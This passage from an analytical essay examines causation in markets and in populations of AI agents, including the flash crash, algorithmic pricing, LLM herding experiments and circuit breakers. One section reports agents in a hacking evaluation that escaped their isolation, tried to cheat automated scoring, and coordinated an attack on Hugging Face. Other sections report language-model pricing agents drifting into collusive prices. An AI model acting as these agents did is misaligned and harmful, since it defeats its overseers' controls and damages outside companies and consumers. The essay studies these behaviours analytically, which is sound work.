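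Khandani and Lo also used transaction data to simulate a simple market maker, which earns small profits by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. They found that this strategy lost money in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after. They concluded that many funds were reducing their borrowing at once and that real market makers had suddenly withdrawn capital, starting on 8 August. They also identified two waves of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and the other from the market's opening on 6 August until 1:00 p.m.

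The supposed system-level cause is market-wide deleveraging, the total amount by which funds cut their borrowed positions. No fund could see that total, but each could see the prices of its own holdings. A fund with a loss limit would react to those prices regardless of whose sales had moved them. The total is a much worse candidate for a cause than the prices, because it doesn't specify which shares were sold. A billion dollars of forced sales hurts a fund that owns the same shares but may not affect one that owns different shares. The total therefore fails the realizer test for individual funds, as the number of sellers does in version B of the toy market.

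Nothing in the episode works well as a stand-in for an intervention. The withdrawal of market makers presumably changed how far each sale moved prices, but the losses may have caused the withdrawal. Common causes are also hard to rule out. Lenders could have demanded repayment from many funds at once, or funds could have sold at the same time because their models were similar. A 45-minute burst of selling looks more like the closing of one or a few large portfolios than hundreds of separate decisions, but simulated returns don't show who sold or why. The evidence best supports the shorthand verdict that "deleveraging" was a name for many funds' trades, which probably harmed other funds by moving the prices of shares they also held.

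### 6 May 2010

Researchers know much more about the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, because they have a record of every trade in the E-mini, the main futures contract tracking the S&P 500, and know the rule that one large selling program followed.

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when volatility was already unusually high, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and prices had fallen rapidly.

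Volume is a system-level variable, and this program used it to set its selling rate. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program aimed to sell at a rate of 9,000 a minute, and if 200,000 did, it aimed for 18,000. It couldn't have responded to who was trading, because the exchange published the price and size of each trade but not the traders' names. The program's rule is therefore enough to show that the claim that heavy trading made it sell faster passes both the intervention test and the realizer test. Like stress in version A, volume was a cause, but it wasn't separate from the trades that made it up.

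It is harder to show that this response caused the crash. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's blog post, describes a loop in which the program's selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. But each contract the program sold raised its next target by only 0.09 of a contract. For the loop to sustain itself, each contract sold had to lead to more than eleven contracts of trading in total, because 9% of eleven is just under one.

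That could happen if buyers quickly resold contracts to one another, but we would need to know how much of the trading would have happened without the program. Bad news can make everybody trade more, so it could have raised the volume even without the program. It couldn't have affected the program directly, because the program didn't use news as an input.

The program was also far from the only seller. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that all "fundamental" sellers, who were reducing their holdings and not just trading back and forth, together sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. The program's direct effect on prices is disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data company Nanex thinks the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders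 were market orders, which execute immediately.

### Did the crash change how fast traders behaved?

Kirilenko and colleagues tested something close to a claim about a regime. They had records for more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. Among accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but never held much, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. For each group, they measured how second-by-second changes in holdings were related to price changes in the same second and the previous 20 seconds. They then checked whether this relationship was different while prices were crashing.

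The relationship between market makers' holdings and past price changes was different during the fall. For high-frequency traders, only one of the 20 lagged price changes had a significantly different relationship with holdings, and a joint test gave little sign that their trading pattern had changed. This counts against the idea that the crash made the fastest programs trade differently, although a test covering about 13 minutes could miss a small change.

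But a program can respond strongly to the market without changing its rule. Program 1 in version A follows the same rule in calm and in stress, yet the regime determines whether it sells. Shortly before trading stopped, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. This selling may have been their normal response to falling prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions from these comparisons because prices and holdings affect each other. The order of events can be misleading. In their data from the three previous days, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick, the smallest possible price step, in the second after high-frequency traders bought. This could be mistaken for evidence that their buying pushed the price up.

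However, high-frequency traders may have been reacting before everyone else. Of the last 100 contracts traded before each rise in the lowest asking price, they accounted for 57.7% of the purchases made by accepting an existing offer, compared with their usual 34%. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits a theory in which fast traders see a signal and buy at old prices before slower traders can update their offers. In that case, the signal is a common cause of the purchases and the price rise.

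### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 p.m., the E-mini market had waiting buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilized and soon began to recover. By 3:08 they were almost back to their level before the drop.

This halt is the closest thing to an intervention in the episode. The selling program is a useful comparison because, according to FOW, it kept running until 2:51 while prices were rising. So its selling was not enough to keep the market falling.

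But the halt wasn't a clean test of whether falling prices caused the selling. The software was designed to stop trading if a cascade of orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points, so the halt came when the market was already in an extreme state and a recovery might have been close anyway. Besides freezing the price, the halt gave traders five seconds to enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopened with an auction. Any of these might have brought buyers back, and one halt isn't enough to tell which did.

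Prices of some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini, the main index contract, began to recover. Part of the selling came from stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Each stop-loss order depended on the price of a particular share, so that price was a cause of the sale. "The crash" describes this cause only roughly, since some of the orders were still triggering sales while the E-mini was rising.

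### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Petrol stations provide a different kind of evidence because they adopted pricing software at different times. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes to a federal authority, which shares them with price-comparison services. A station's software can therefore follow rivals' prices almost immediately.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these price records to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as adjusting them more often and reacting faster to rivals. They estimated that margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations that had competitors, but not at those that had none. In markets with two stations, margins didn't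 change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could be misleading, because stations choose whether to adopt and may have done so where margins were about to rise anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that changes the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through that cause. If headquarters promotes the software across the country, a station may adopt it for reasons unrelated to its local market. This stands in for an intervention on the station's software, as long as headquarters didn't also change its pricing policy in some other way.

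The comparison between one adopter and two suggests that each program's behaviour depends on the other's, and makes it unlikely that the software simply charges more everywhere. Margins also took about a year to start rising after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with programs learning that price cuts provoke quick responses. Another possible explanation is a shared supplier, whose code could treat two of its own customers differently from other competitors. This can't be ruled out from the price records, because they don't include the code.

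The system-level variable here is whether the whole local market uses the software. A station doesn't need to detect this, because it can react to its rival's prices. In a market with two stations, "the whole market has adopted" means only that both stations have adopted the software. The study therefore gives good evidence that competitors' software makes a difference, but this looks like sideways causation between two stations, and the market-level description is shorthand for it.

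### Using the calendar to test volatility funds

A similar source of outside variation could help test the claim that volatility forced funds to sell in November 2026. Suppose a fund calculates volatility from the last 21 trading days, and the market moved by 5% on one of those days and by 1% on each of the others. This gives an annual volatility of about 23%, so a fund with a 10% target holds 43% of its money in shares.

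The 5% day drops out of the calculation once it is more than 21 trading days old. If another 1% day replaces it, measured volatility falls to about 16%, and the fund raises its holding to 63%. The timing of that purchase depends on the 5% day a month earlier. A researcher with the fund's trading records could check whether it buys on many such dates. News might explain one of these purchases, but it is unlikely to coincide with all of them.

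Other investors can predict these dates and may buy in advance, so a rise in prices would be weak evidence that the funds were buying. The researcher therefore needs data on the funds' own trades. The method, like feeding a program false prices, tests only how a fund responds to its measure of volatility.

### Simulated markets with language models

When programs run on language models, it is harder to work out their responses from a written rule, but researchers can put them in simulated markets and control the information they receive. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had such programs set prices for competing firms. The programs quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

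In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated share market whose agents followed instructions to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The market produced bubbles and other features of real markets. He also intervened on the system-level information that agents receive, by varying the market conditions presented to them, and recorded how their decisions changed.

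Such experiments can address the reflection problem. If all the agents run on one model, an experimenter can give some of them a false price history while keeping their instructions and news the same. If those agents trade differently from the rest, the shared model can't fully explain their behavior. Replacing the model in half of the agents would show how much of their agreement came from sharing a model. The results might not hold in a real market, where the mix of models and instructions may be very different.

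## Finding evidence on platforms and among AI agents

A platform can easily show half of its users a false number of likes, whereas an exchange can't legally show half of its traders a false price. Because the platform computes the number itself, it can change what people or agents see without changing the posts, the news or the software. If it chooses at random who sees which number, the two groups will be alike on average in every other respect, including any code they share, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the number or from chance.

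Experimenters can also hide the number altogether. This is simpler, but an agent that sees no likes gets a different prompt and may behave differently for that reason alone. If experimenters show a false number instead, everyone sees the same kind of display and only the value varies. But a false number, like the engineer's false zero, tests the published signal but not the regime behind it.

### Music charts turned upside down

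The model for much of this work is Music Lab, a website where Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran experiments with human visitors. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of the first two experiments, published in 2006, eight separate copies of the site showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and a ninth showed no counts. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict when visitors could see the counts.

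True download counts can't show how much seeing the counts adds to a song's success, because a song with many downloads may simply be better. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) therefore inverted the songs' true popularity in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least downloaded songs looked like the most popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Song quality can't explain this, since the inversion favoured the songs that earlier visitors had liked least. But songs with high intrinsic appeal eventually recovered, so the counts influenced people's choices without fully determining them.

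If a site ranks songs by downloads, a false download count also changes a song's position on the page. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed Music Lab data from 14,000 users, separating which songs they sampled and which they then downloaded. Social influence affected only which songs users sampled, and a song's position on the page helped to transmit that influence. So a popular song may get more downloads only because its popularity led more people to try it.

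### AI agents in the same market

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original Music Lab design with 168,480 AI agents. The agents couldn't hear music, so the experiment used the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend.

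The researchers tested 13 language models and used only one model in each population. For each model, they ran 17 separate worlds:

| Number of worlds | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with the number of earlier recommendations |
| 8 | 720 | The same counts, with the most recommended titles first |

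Visible counts shifted all 13 models' recommendations away from those in the world without counts. Hashemi and colleagues measured this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if every song has the same share of recommendations in both worlds. The average was about nine times the human figure with titles in random order and about four times with sorted titles. These ratios can exaggerate the difference in how far the shares moved, because divergence grows faster than the shift itself. If two songs were equally popular without counts, a 60:40 split would score 0.02 and a 90:10 split would score 0.37, about eighteen times as much for a shift four times as large.

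People also corrected their early mistakes more reliably. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched the songs' appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. When the titles were sorted, the average change among the agents was close to zero. Models that reason at length before answering generally followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence.

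The best evidence that the counts influenced the agents comes from comparing the eight worlds within each condition. They had the same model, songs and instructions, so none of these can explain why different songs did well in different worlds. Chance alone can't explain it either, because two groups of 720 agents that saw no counts made almost the same recommendations. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did for all 13 models when titles were sorted, and for 12 when they were in random order. Those early differences were largely luck, so they worked rather like a small random change to the published signal.

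The counts also pass the realizer test, because an agent that saw 40 recommendations for a song could not tell which agents had made them. This market is therefore much closer to version A of the toy market than to version B.

But Hashemi and colleagues never published a false count, so they didn't test how far a bad song could rise because of one. The comparison with people is also rough, since the human visitors listened to different songs and chose how many to sample. The researchers say a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out such differences as the explanation.

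### Likes and position in a news feed

*Agentic Microphysics* reports an experiment that did include false popularity. Agents repeatedly visited a feed of 48 news items, shuffled before each visit, and decided which to endorse. Depending on the condition, the feed hid the likes, showed the agents' real likes, or showed numbers chosen by the experimenters.

The agents chose almost exclusively from the first few items and almost never chose items near the bottom, however many likes those items displayed. Because the order was random, neither the items' quality nor their likes can explain this. Among the items near the top, having any likes made an item more likely to be chosen, but having more likes made no systematic difference. In List and Menzies's terms, the difference-maker was "has at least one like", and the exact number of likes was too specific to be one.

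This result is hard to weigh because *Agentic Microphysics* doesn't name the model or give the number of agents or the size of the effects, and the study it cites, by Prandi and colleagues, is an unpublished manuscript. A similar pattern appears in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), where the first three posts in the feed received 70% of the agents' engagement. Agents engaged with the same news 4.67 times as often when it was moved up the feed as when it was attributed to celebrities.

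Hashemi and colleagues, however, found little preference for items at the top of the list in most of their models. Their agents had to choose exactly four short titles, while agents in a news feed may be free to stop after the first few posts. The models may also have differed. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to give the same models both tasks.

"Position" is also ambiguous for a language model. A person scrolls down a feed, but a model receives the whole feed as one piece of text and can be sensitive to where information sits in a long text. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* therefore calls for simulations that separate a post's rank from its place in the prompt. For example, an experimenter could list the posts in random order and state each one's rank beside it. If agents still preferred whichever posts came first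 in the prompt, the ranking itself would not be influencing them.

The claim that Moltbook's ranking changed how its agents write needs another comparison. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 trials, each with 12 agents discussing a question of platform policy for six rounds. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Agents in one condition saw only the topic, while those in another also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. By the last round, posts in the second condition were slightly more alike in wording, by about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

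That doesn't show that the ranking had any effect, because the agents with a feed also read one another's posts and may just have picked up phrases from them, which would be sideways causation from one agent to another. Usman and Williamson recommend adding a condition with an unranked feed. On Moltbook, too, replies could explain what looks like an effect of upvotes.

Recommenders are harder to test from records, because the popularity data a recommender uses today partly depends on what it showed people yesterday. Hashemi and colleagues cite research in which such loops made people's choices more alike and amplified existing differences in popularity. But a platform can copy a recommender, which it can't do with a person. It could give the original the true list of trending topics and the copy a false one, then compare what each would promote, without showing users the results.

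### Competing for a scarce resource

In some situations, the best choice is the opposite of what most others choose. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly competed for a limited resource, such as charging slots. The agents ran on small language models (at most 410 million parameters) from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and the agents that had held back won. Otherwise, the agents that had tried won.

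The published signal was a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,". Each agent's model predicted the next number, and the software turned this into a probability *f* that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

where *p* is a setting between 0 and 1 that belongs to that agent. Suppose *f* is 80%. An agent with a *p* of 1 follows the forecast and tries with a probability of 80%. An agent with a *p* of 0 does the opposite and tries with a probability of 20%. If *p* is 0.5, the agent tries half the time whatever the forecast, so the published numbers have no influence on it. One of the seven agents started with that setting.

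Johnson compared populations with different combinations of three features: a mixture of models, values of *p* that adapted to wins and losses, and a tendency to form groups. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the most sophisticated populations overloaded it more often than agents that acted independently at random. When it could serve more than about half, they almost never overloaded it. This is largely because the agents that could form groups usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over. Three agents trying at once will overload a resource that can serve two, but not one that can serve four.

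The worst case was a resource that could serve only one agent. With all three features present, the agents overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, whereas seven agents that each tried at random with a probability of 1/7 would overload it in 26%. The formula suggests that a feedback loop through the published numbers caused the excess overloads. After several rounds of high demand, the models forecast another overload, so the agents with a low *p* try, which keeps demand high. This would also explain why the agents with a high *p*, which hold back when they expect an overload, won 84.2% of the time.

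Johnson didn't test this by changing the published numbers, but an experimenter could do so by giving the agents the numbers from a different run. These would look just as realistic, but the agents' own actions would no longer affect them. If the overloads became much rarer, the loop would be the likely cause. Even then, the result might be weak evidence about spontaneous behaviour in groups of agents, because Johnson's agents form groups through separate code written for that purpose. He leaves open whether agents would form similar groups without it.

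### A convention that nobody publishes

A population can also agree on something without any published signal. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) usually ran groups of 24 agents, all on the same model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. At each step, the software paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five encounters, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population. Groups on each model still came to agree on a single letter.

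This resembles version B, except that each agent meets random partners instead of fixed neighbours. If 18 of the other 23 agents would currently choose M, an agent's next partner has a 78% probability of choosing M, whichever 18 they are. The letter's popularity therefore determines how likely an agent is to encounter it, even though nobody shows the agents how popular it is.

But once you know an agent's last five encounters, the state of the rest of the population makes no further difference to its next choice. So the popularity of M is a cause, but it affects choices only through individual meetings. Bunge's description, in which parts act only on other parts, fits this case well.

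Flint Ashery and colleagues also intervened by introducing agents that always chose one of two letters after a group had agreed on the other. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) in a Llama 3 population to 67% in a Llama 2 population. So agents respond when the population around them changes, though the intervention changed some of the components rather than a signal.

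The researchers claim that a group can be biased even if its members aren't. With two letters to choose from, Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no significant preference, yet the groups were much more likely to settle on M. The data for Llama 3.1 suggest that each agent already had a bias towards M, rather than getting it from the group, but that the bias appeared only with certain memories, which the agents gained by playing the game. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

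Shared training might explain the agreement itself. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked whether they recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents may have been repeating what they learned from published research on such games.

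In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models they questioned all answered as if they were playing against a single opponent. If every pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. Knowing the game also doesn't determine which letter to choose, and it can't explain why a few stubborn agents can overturn an agreement. These points are convincing, but training could still explain why agents repeat a choice that worked, which is essential to how the group reaches agreement.

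### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how it happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

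By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack, and about 60% of the messages and files concerned it. An agent that arrived at that point found a large project already under way, so the state of the board may have led agents to join.

However, the agents had much in common before they found the board. They ran on a small number of OpenAI's models, so they probably shared much of their training. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, which gave them the same reason to look for a way to cheat the automated scoring. Many had started trying to cheat before they found the board.

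Some agents may also have been following particular requests. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received assignments traceable to that agent. An agent that accepts an assignment from another agent is responding to a message, and it might have accepted the same assignment on an otherwise empty board.

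The messages clearly affected what the agents could do, since METR found that together they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. But nobody has established whether the number of agents taking part had any influence beyond the messages they sent. METR's data cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but those that never found the board would make a poor comparison group, because agents usually found it while trying to cheat.

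Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating a harmless version of the episode in a sealed simulation, with no real company as the target:

| What to vary | What to hold fixed | What a difference in joining would show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents can see the board | Model and task | Communication matters |
| How many agents appear to have joined | Model, task, and the information and requests on the board | The collective state matters |
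| Whether the assigned task is possible | Model and board | The task matters |
| Which training the model has received | Task and board | Training matters |

The second row is the test of downward causation. In a small experiment of this kind, Usman and Williamson showed agents the same number of persuasive posts from either one account or four. Four accounts didn't reliably change the agents' views more than one did. But seeing four accounts argue about platform policy is very different from seeing hundreds of agents work on a shared project, so this is only weak evidence that the board's collective state has no influence.

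Several of the explanations could be true at once. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If some did, the training would be a structuring cause in Dretske's sense, and seeing other agents join in could still be the trigger.

### How these experiments mislead

A prompt can suggest the answer the experimenter hopes to find. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier study of herding in which each agent read a sentence saying how many others had chosen each answer. Leading models identified this as a test of conformity. When agents had to work out the others' opinions from a discussion, herding shrank, and in some versions of the experiment it disappeared. The criticism applies most strongly to claims about conversation. A platform that displays vote counts shows its agents what the majority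 chose, so an experiment about that platform should show them too.

Some prompts go further and tell the agents how to behave. In the simulated stock market of *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), the software told agents how many of them were using each trading style. Qwen agents assigned a tendency to herd switched to the majority's style earlier and on weaker evidence than Qwen agents without it. Other models assigned the same tendency didn't reliably do so. If agents herd only when their prompt tells them to, the experiment mostly shows that they follow prompts.

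*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 agents running on a Qwen model. Some prompts said that users typically respond with about 80% likes, 15% reposts and 5% quotes, and the agents' behaviour changed systematically with such statements. Peng and colleagues warn that default prompts aren't blank controls, and they recommend an explicit baseline that mentions no norm. The agents also saw each post's true number of likes and reposts, which the researchers didn't manipulate, so a popular post might have attracted more responses because of its content rather than because of those numbers.

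Another problem arises when one model runs the whole population. If the model has a quirk, all 720 agents share it, so adding more agents doesn't average it out. Usman and Williamson avoid overstating their evidence by counting whole trials rather than individual posts and by reporting each model separately. In one small Qwen model, the ranked feed reduced the share of agents that kept an opposing view by 12.5 percentage points, while in a small Gemma model it had no effect. An average of the two results wouldn't describe either model, and it couldn't be used to predict what happens when both kinds of agent share a platform, because each would then react to the other's posts and votes.

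Finally, an experiment may give agents a signal that they wouldn't have in real use. Johnson's agents always receive the exact number of others that recently tried to use the resource, but a car looking for a charging slot may have data only on whether the nearest one is free. Similarly, if a Moltbook agent's software downloads posts without their vote counts, the counts can't influence the agent directly, even if the same model reacts strongly to them in a laboratory. The operator can check this in the log of what the software sent to the model.

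## Choosing where to intervene

Suppose programs 1 to 8 are about to sell in the toy market, and the exchange wants fewer sales at the following step. It can stop some of the eight for one step, or let them all sell and publish a false number. The table shows how many programs sell at the following step.

| Version | No action | Stop program 1 | Stop program 4 | Stop programs 1, 2 and 3 | Publish a five |
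|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

In version A, stopping any one or two programs changes nothing, because at least six others still sell, and then all ten sell. Stopping any three leaves only five selling, and the selling then ends for good. An exchange that tried stopping one program and then two would see no effect and might give up before trying three.

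In version C, stopping any one program lowers the next count from eight to seven. If the exchange stops program 2 for a step, program 2 then goes back to selling but program 8 holds from then on, so the lasting change is in a program that the exchange didn't stop.

In version B, it matters which program the exchange stops. Stopping program 4 prevents the next sales by programs 3 and 5, which both need program 4 to sell first. Stopping program 1 affects only program 2, since program 10 wasn't going to sell anyway. The gap widens over time. The programs make twelve more sales before the selling ends if the exchange does nothing, nine if it stops program 1, and seven if it stops program 4.

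This suggests that if an effect is realization-insensitive, meaning it would be the same whichever programs made up the total, the exchange should act on the signal or impose a constraint. If the effect depends on which programs sold, the exchange should first find out which ones matter and then act on those. In Version C, the effect depends on the exact number but not on which programs sold, so publishing a lower number works, but the exchange has to decide how much lower.

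A constraint can work even where a signal doesn't. If the exchange accepts at most three sell orders after a stress step, version B has four more sales instead of twelve, even though no program reads the published number. But the limit blocks orders regardless of why anyone placed them.

### Certifying programs and requiring variety

If a regulator certified each program before it entered the market, every program in version A would probably pass, since selling when most others sell is a common way to limit losses. The selling spreads because ten programs have the same rule, which testing one program can't reveal. *Agentic Microphysics* makes a similar point about AI agents, which may behave well in isolation and still take part in a harmful cascade.

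In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had an open-source model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, set prices for competing sellers. When they gave it the demand formula and asked for prices in a single round, it came within 5% of the competitive price in 46 of 50 runs for one seller and 42 of 50 for the other. A certifier might have approved the model on that basis. But when two copies instructed to value future profits competed for many rounds, their prices settled about 22% above the competitive price.

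Testing agents in groups would be better, but the result depends on the group. Three such copies ended up charging 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five only 3% more. A certifier would therefore have to know which market the agent would enter.

Another option is to require variety, so that the programs don't all respond in the same way. Keppo and colleagues paired the patient agent with several kinds of rival:

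| Rival | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| An identical agent | 22% |
| The same model, told to maximise immediate profit | 10% |
| The same model, unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A trial-and-error learning program, still learning | 8% |
| A trial-and-error learning program that had stopped learning | 2% |
| A smaller model of the same family | 21% |

Pairing the larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices. The smaller model took longer to reach a high price, but it learned to follow the larger model, which held its price steady. A law that only required competitors to use different models might therefore achieve little. The differences that lowered prices were in the sellers' goals, their information and how they learned.

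Variety also has a drawback in the toy market. Version C is the same as version A, except that the owners choose ten different thresholds instead of all choosing six. After six sales, all ten programs sell in version A but only six do in version C, so variety stops the selling from spreading. After four sales, no program sells in version A, while four programs in version C go on selling indefinitely. A regulator who feared a sudden collapse would prefer version C, but one who feared an endless selloff might prefer version A.

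### Delaying or withholding a signal

A real exchange can't publish false numbers, but it might delay or average true ones. Delay can prolong the selling. Suppose that in version A two programs sell at one step, and bad news then makes eight sell at the next. If the exchange publishes each count one step late, the programs first react to the two and hold, then react to the eight and all sell. They next react to the step when nobody sold and hold again, and the market alternates between ten sales and none forever. If the exchange instead publishes the average of the last two counts, the published number is five, so the programs hold and the selling ends.

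Withholding a signal works differently. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, the seller that couldn't see its rival's past prices settled at $1.60 and ignored the rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then undercut it at $1.55, whereas two fully informed sellers had converged near $1.80. This fits the standard theory of collusion, in which sellers keep prices high because each can see and punish the other's price cuts. Keppo and colleagues see the result as support for the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing software.

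The exchange or platform also has to choose the right signal to change. If agents pick almost entirely from the top of a feed, as they did in the herding experiment in *Agentic Microphysics*, shuffling the posts should reduce herding more than hiding the likes would.

### Four days of circuit breakers in China

A trading halt is a constraint because it removes the option to trade. The constraint also creates a new signal, since exchanges usually announce the trigger in advance and traders can watch the market approach it.

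Suppose the exchange in version C announces that it will stop trading after any step with nine or more sales. The owners of programs 8, 9 and 10 don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell, so they lower their thresholds to seven. Before the announcement, seven sales led to seven more. Now seven sales lead to ten and the market closes, so the rule has caused the selloff it was meant to contain.

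Many people think something like this happened in China. The CSI 300, a leading index of Chinese shares, fell by 45% between June and August 2015. On 1 January 2016, regulators introduced circuit breakers that stopped trading across the market for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after the pause ended. Regulators suspended the breakers from 8 January.

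These dates and times come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, which tested whether the breakers had pulled prices towards the trigger. The idea of a "magnet effect" goes back to a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, in which traders who would normally spread their sales over time sell early when a halt looks likely, because they fear being locked in.

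Jian and colleagues studied minute-by-minute trading in index futures. As the index approached the 5% trigger for a trading halt, prices were no more likely to fall in any given minute, and ordinary volatility didn't rise. But sudden price jumps became more likely, even after the researchers allowed for volatility, recent price changes and how easy it was to trade. They found no such relationship in a comparison period when the index also fell far enough to trigger a halt but no circuit breakers were in place.

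Without that comparison to a fall of similar size in a market with no breakers, nobody could tell whether traders were reacting to the coming halt or to their losses, because the distance to the trigger also measures how far the market has fallen. Still, the evidence comes from only two episodes. The study detected 10 jumps in 624 minutes with breakers, compared with 13 in 2,700 minutes in the two weeks before. At the earlier rate there would have been about three, so the increase is large, but a few unusual minutes account for most of it.

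*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also finds that the breakers failed to stabilise the market. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that rose to their individual price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold as the index neared the market-wide trigger.

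### Why American halts may have worked better

US exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Their circuit breakers stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% and again at 13%, and close the market for the day at 20%. The exchanges and the industry regulator FINRA concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect.

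Both conclusions come from organisations that run circuit breakers or represent those who do. The magnet effect is also hard to test here, because share traders had almost no time to rush to sell before three of the four halts. Those three came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March the index crossed the trigger one second after trading began. On the first three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, although it might have fallen further without one.

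*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which no historical record allows, according to MIT Sloan's account of the work. In the model, volatility rises sharply as the market approaches the trigger, making a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that their data support this prediction.

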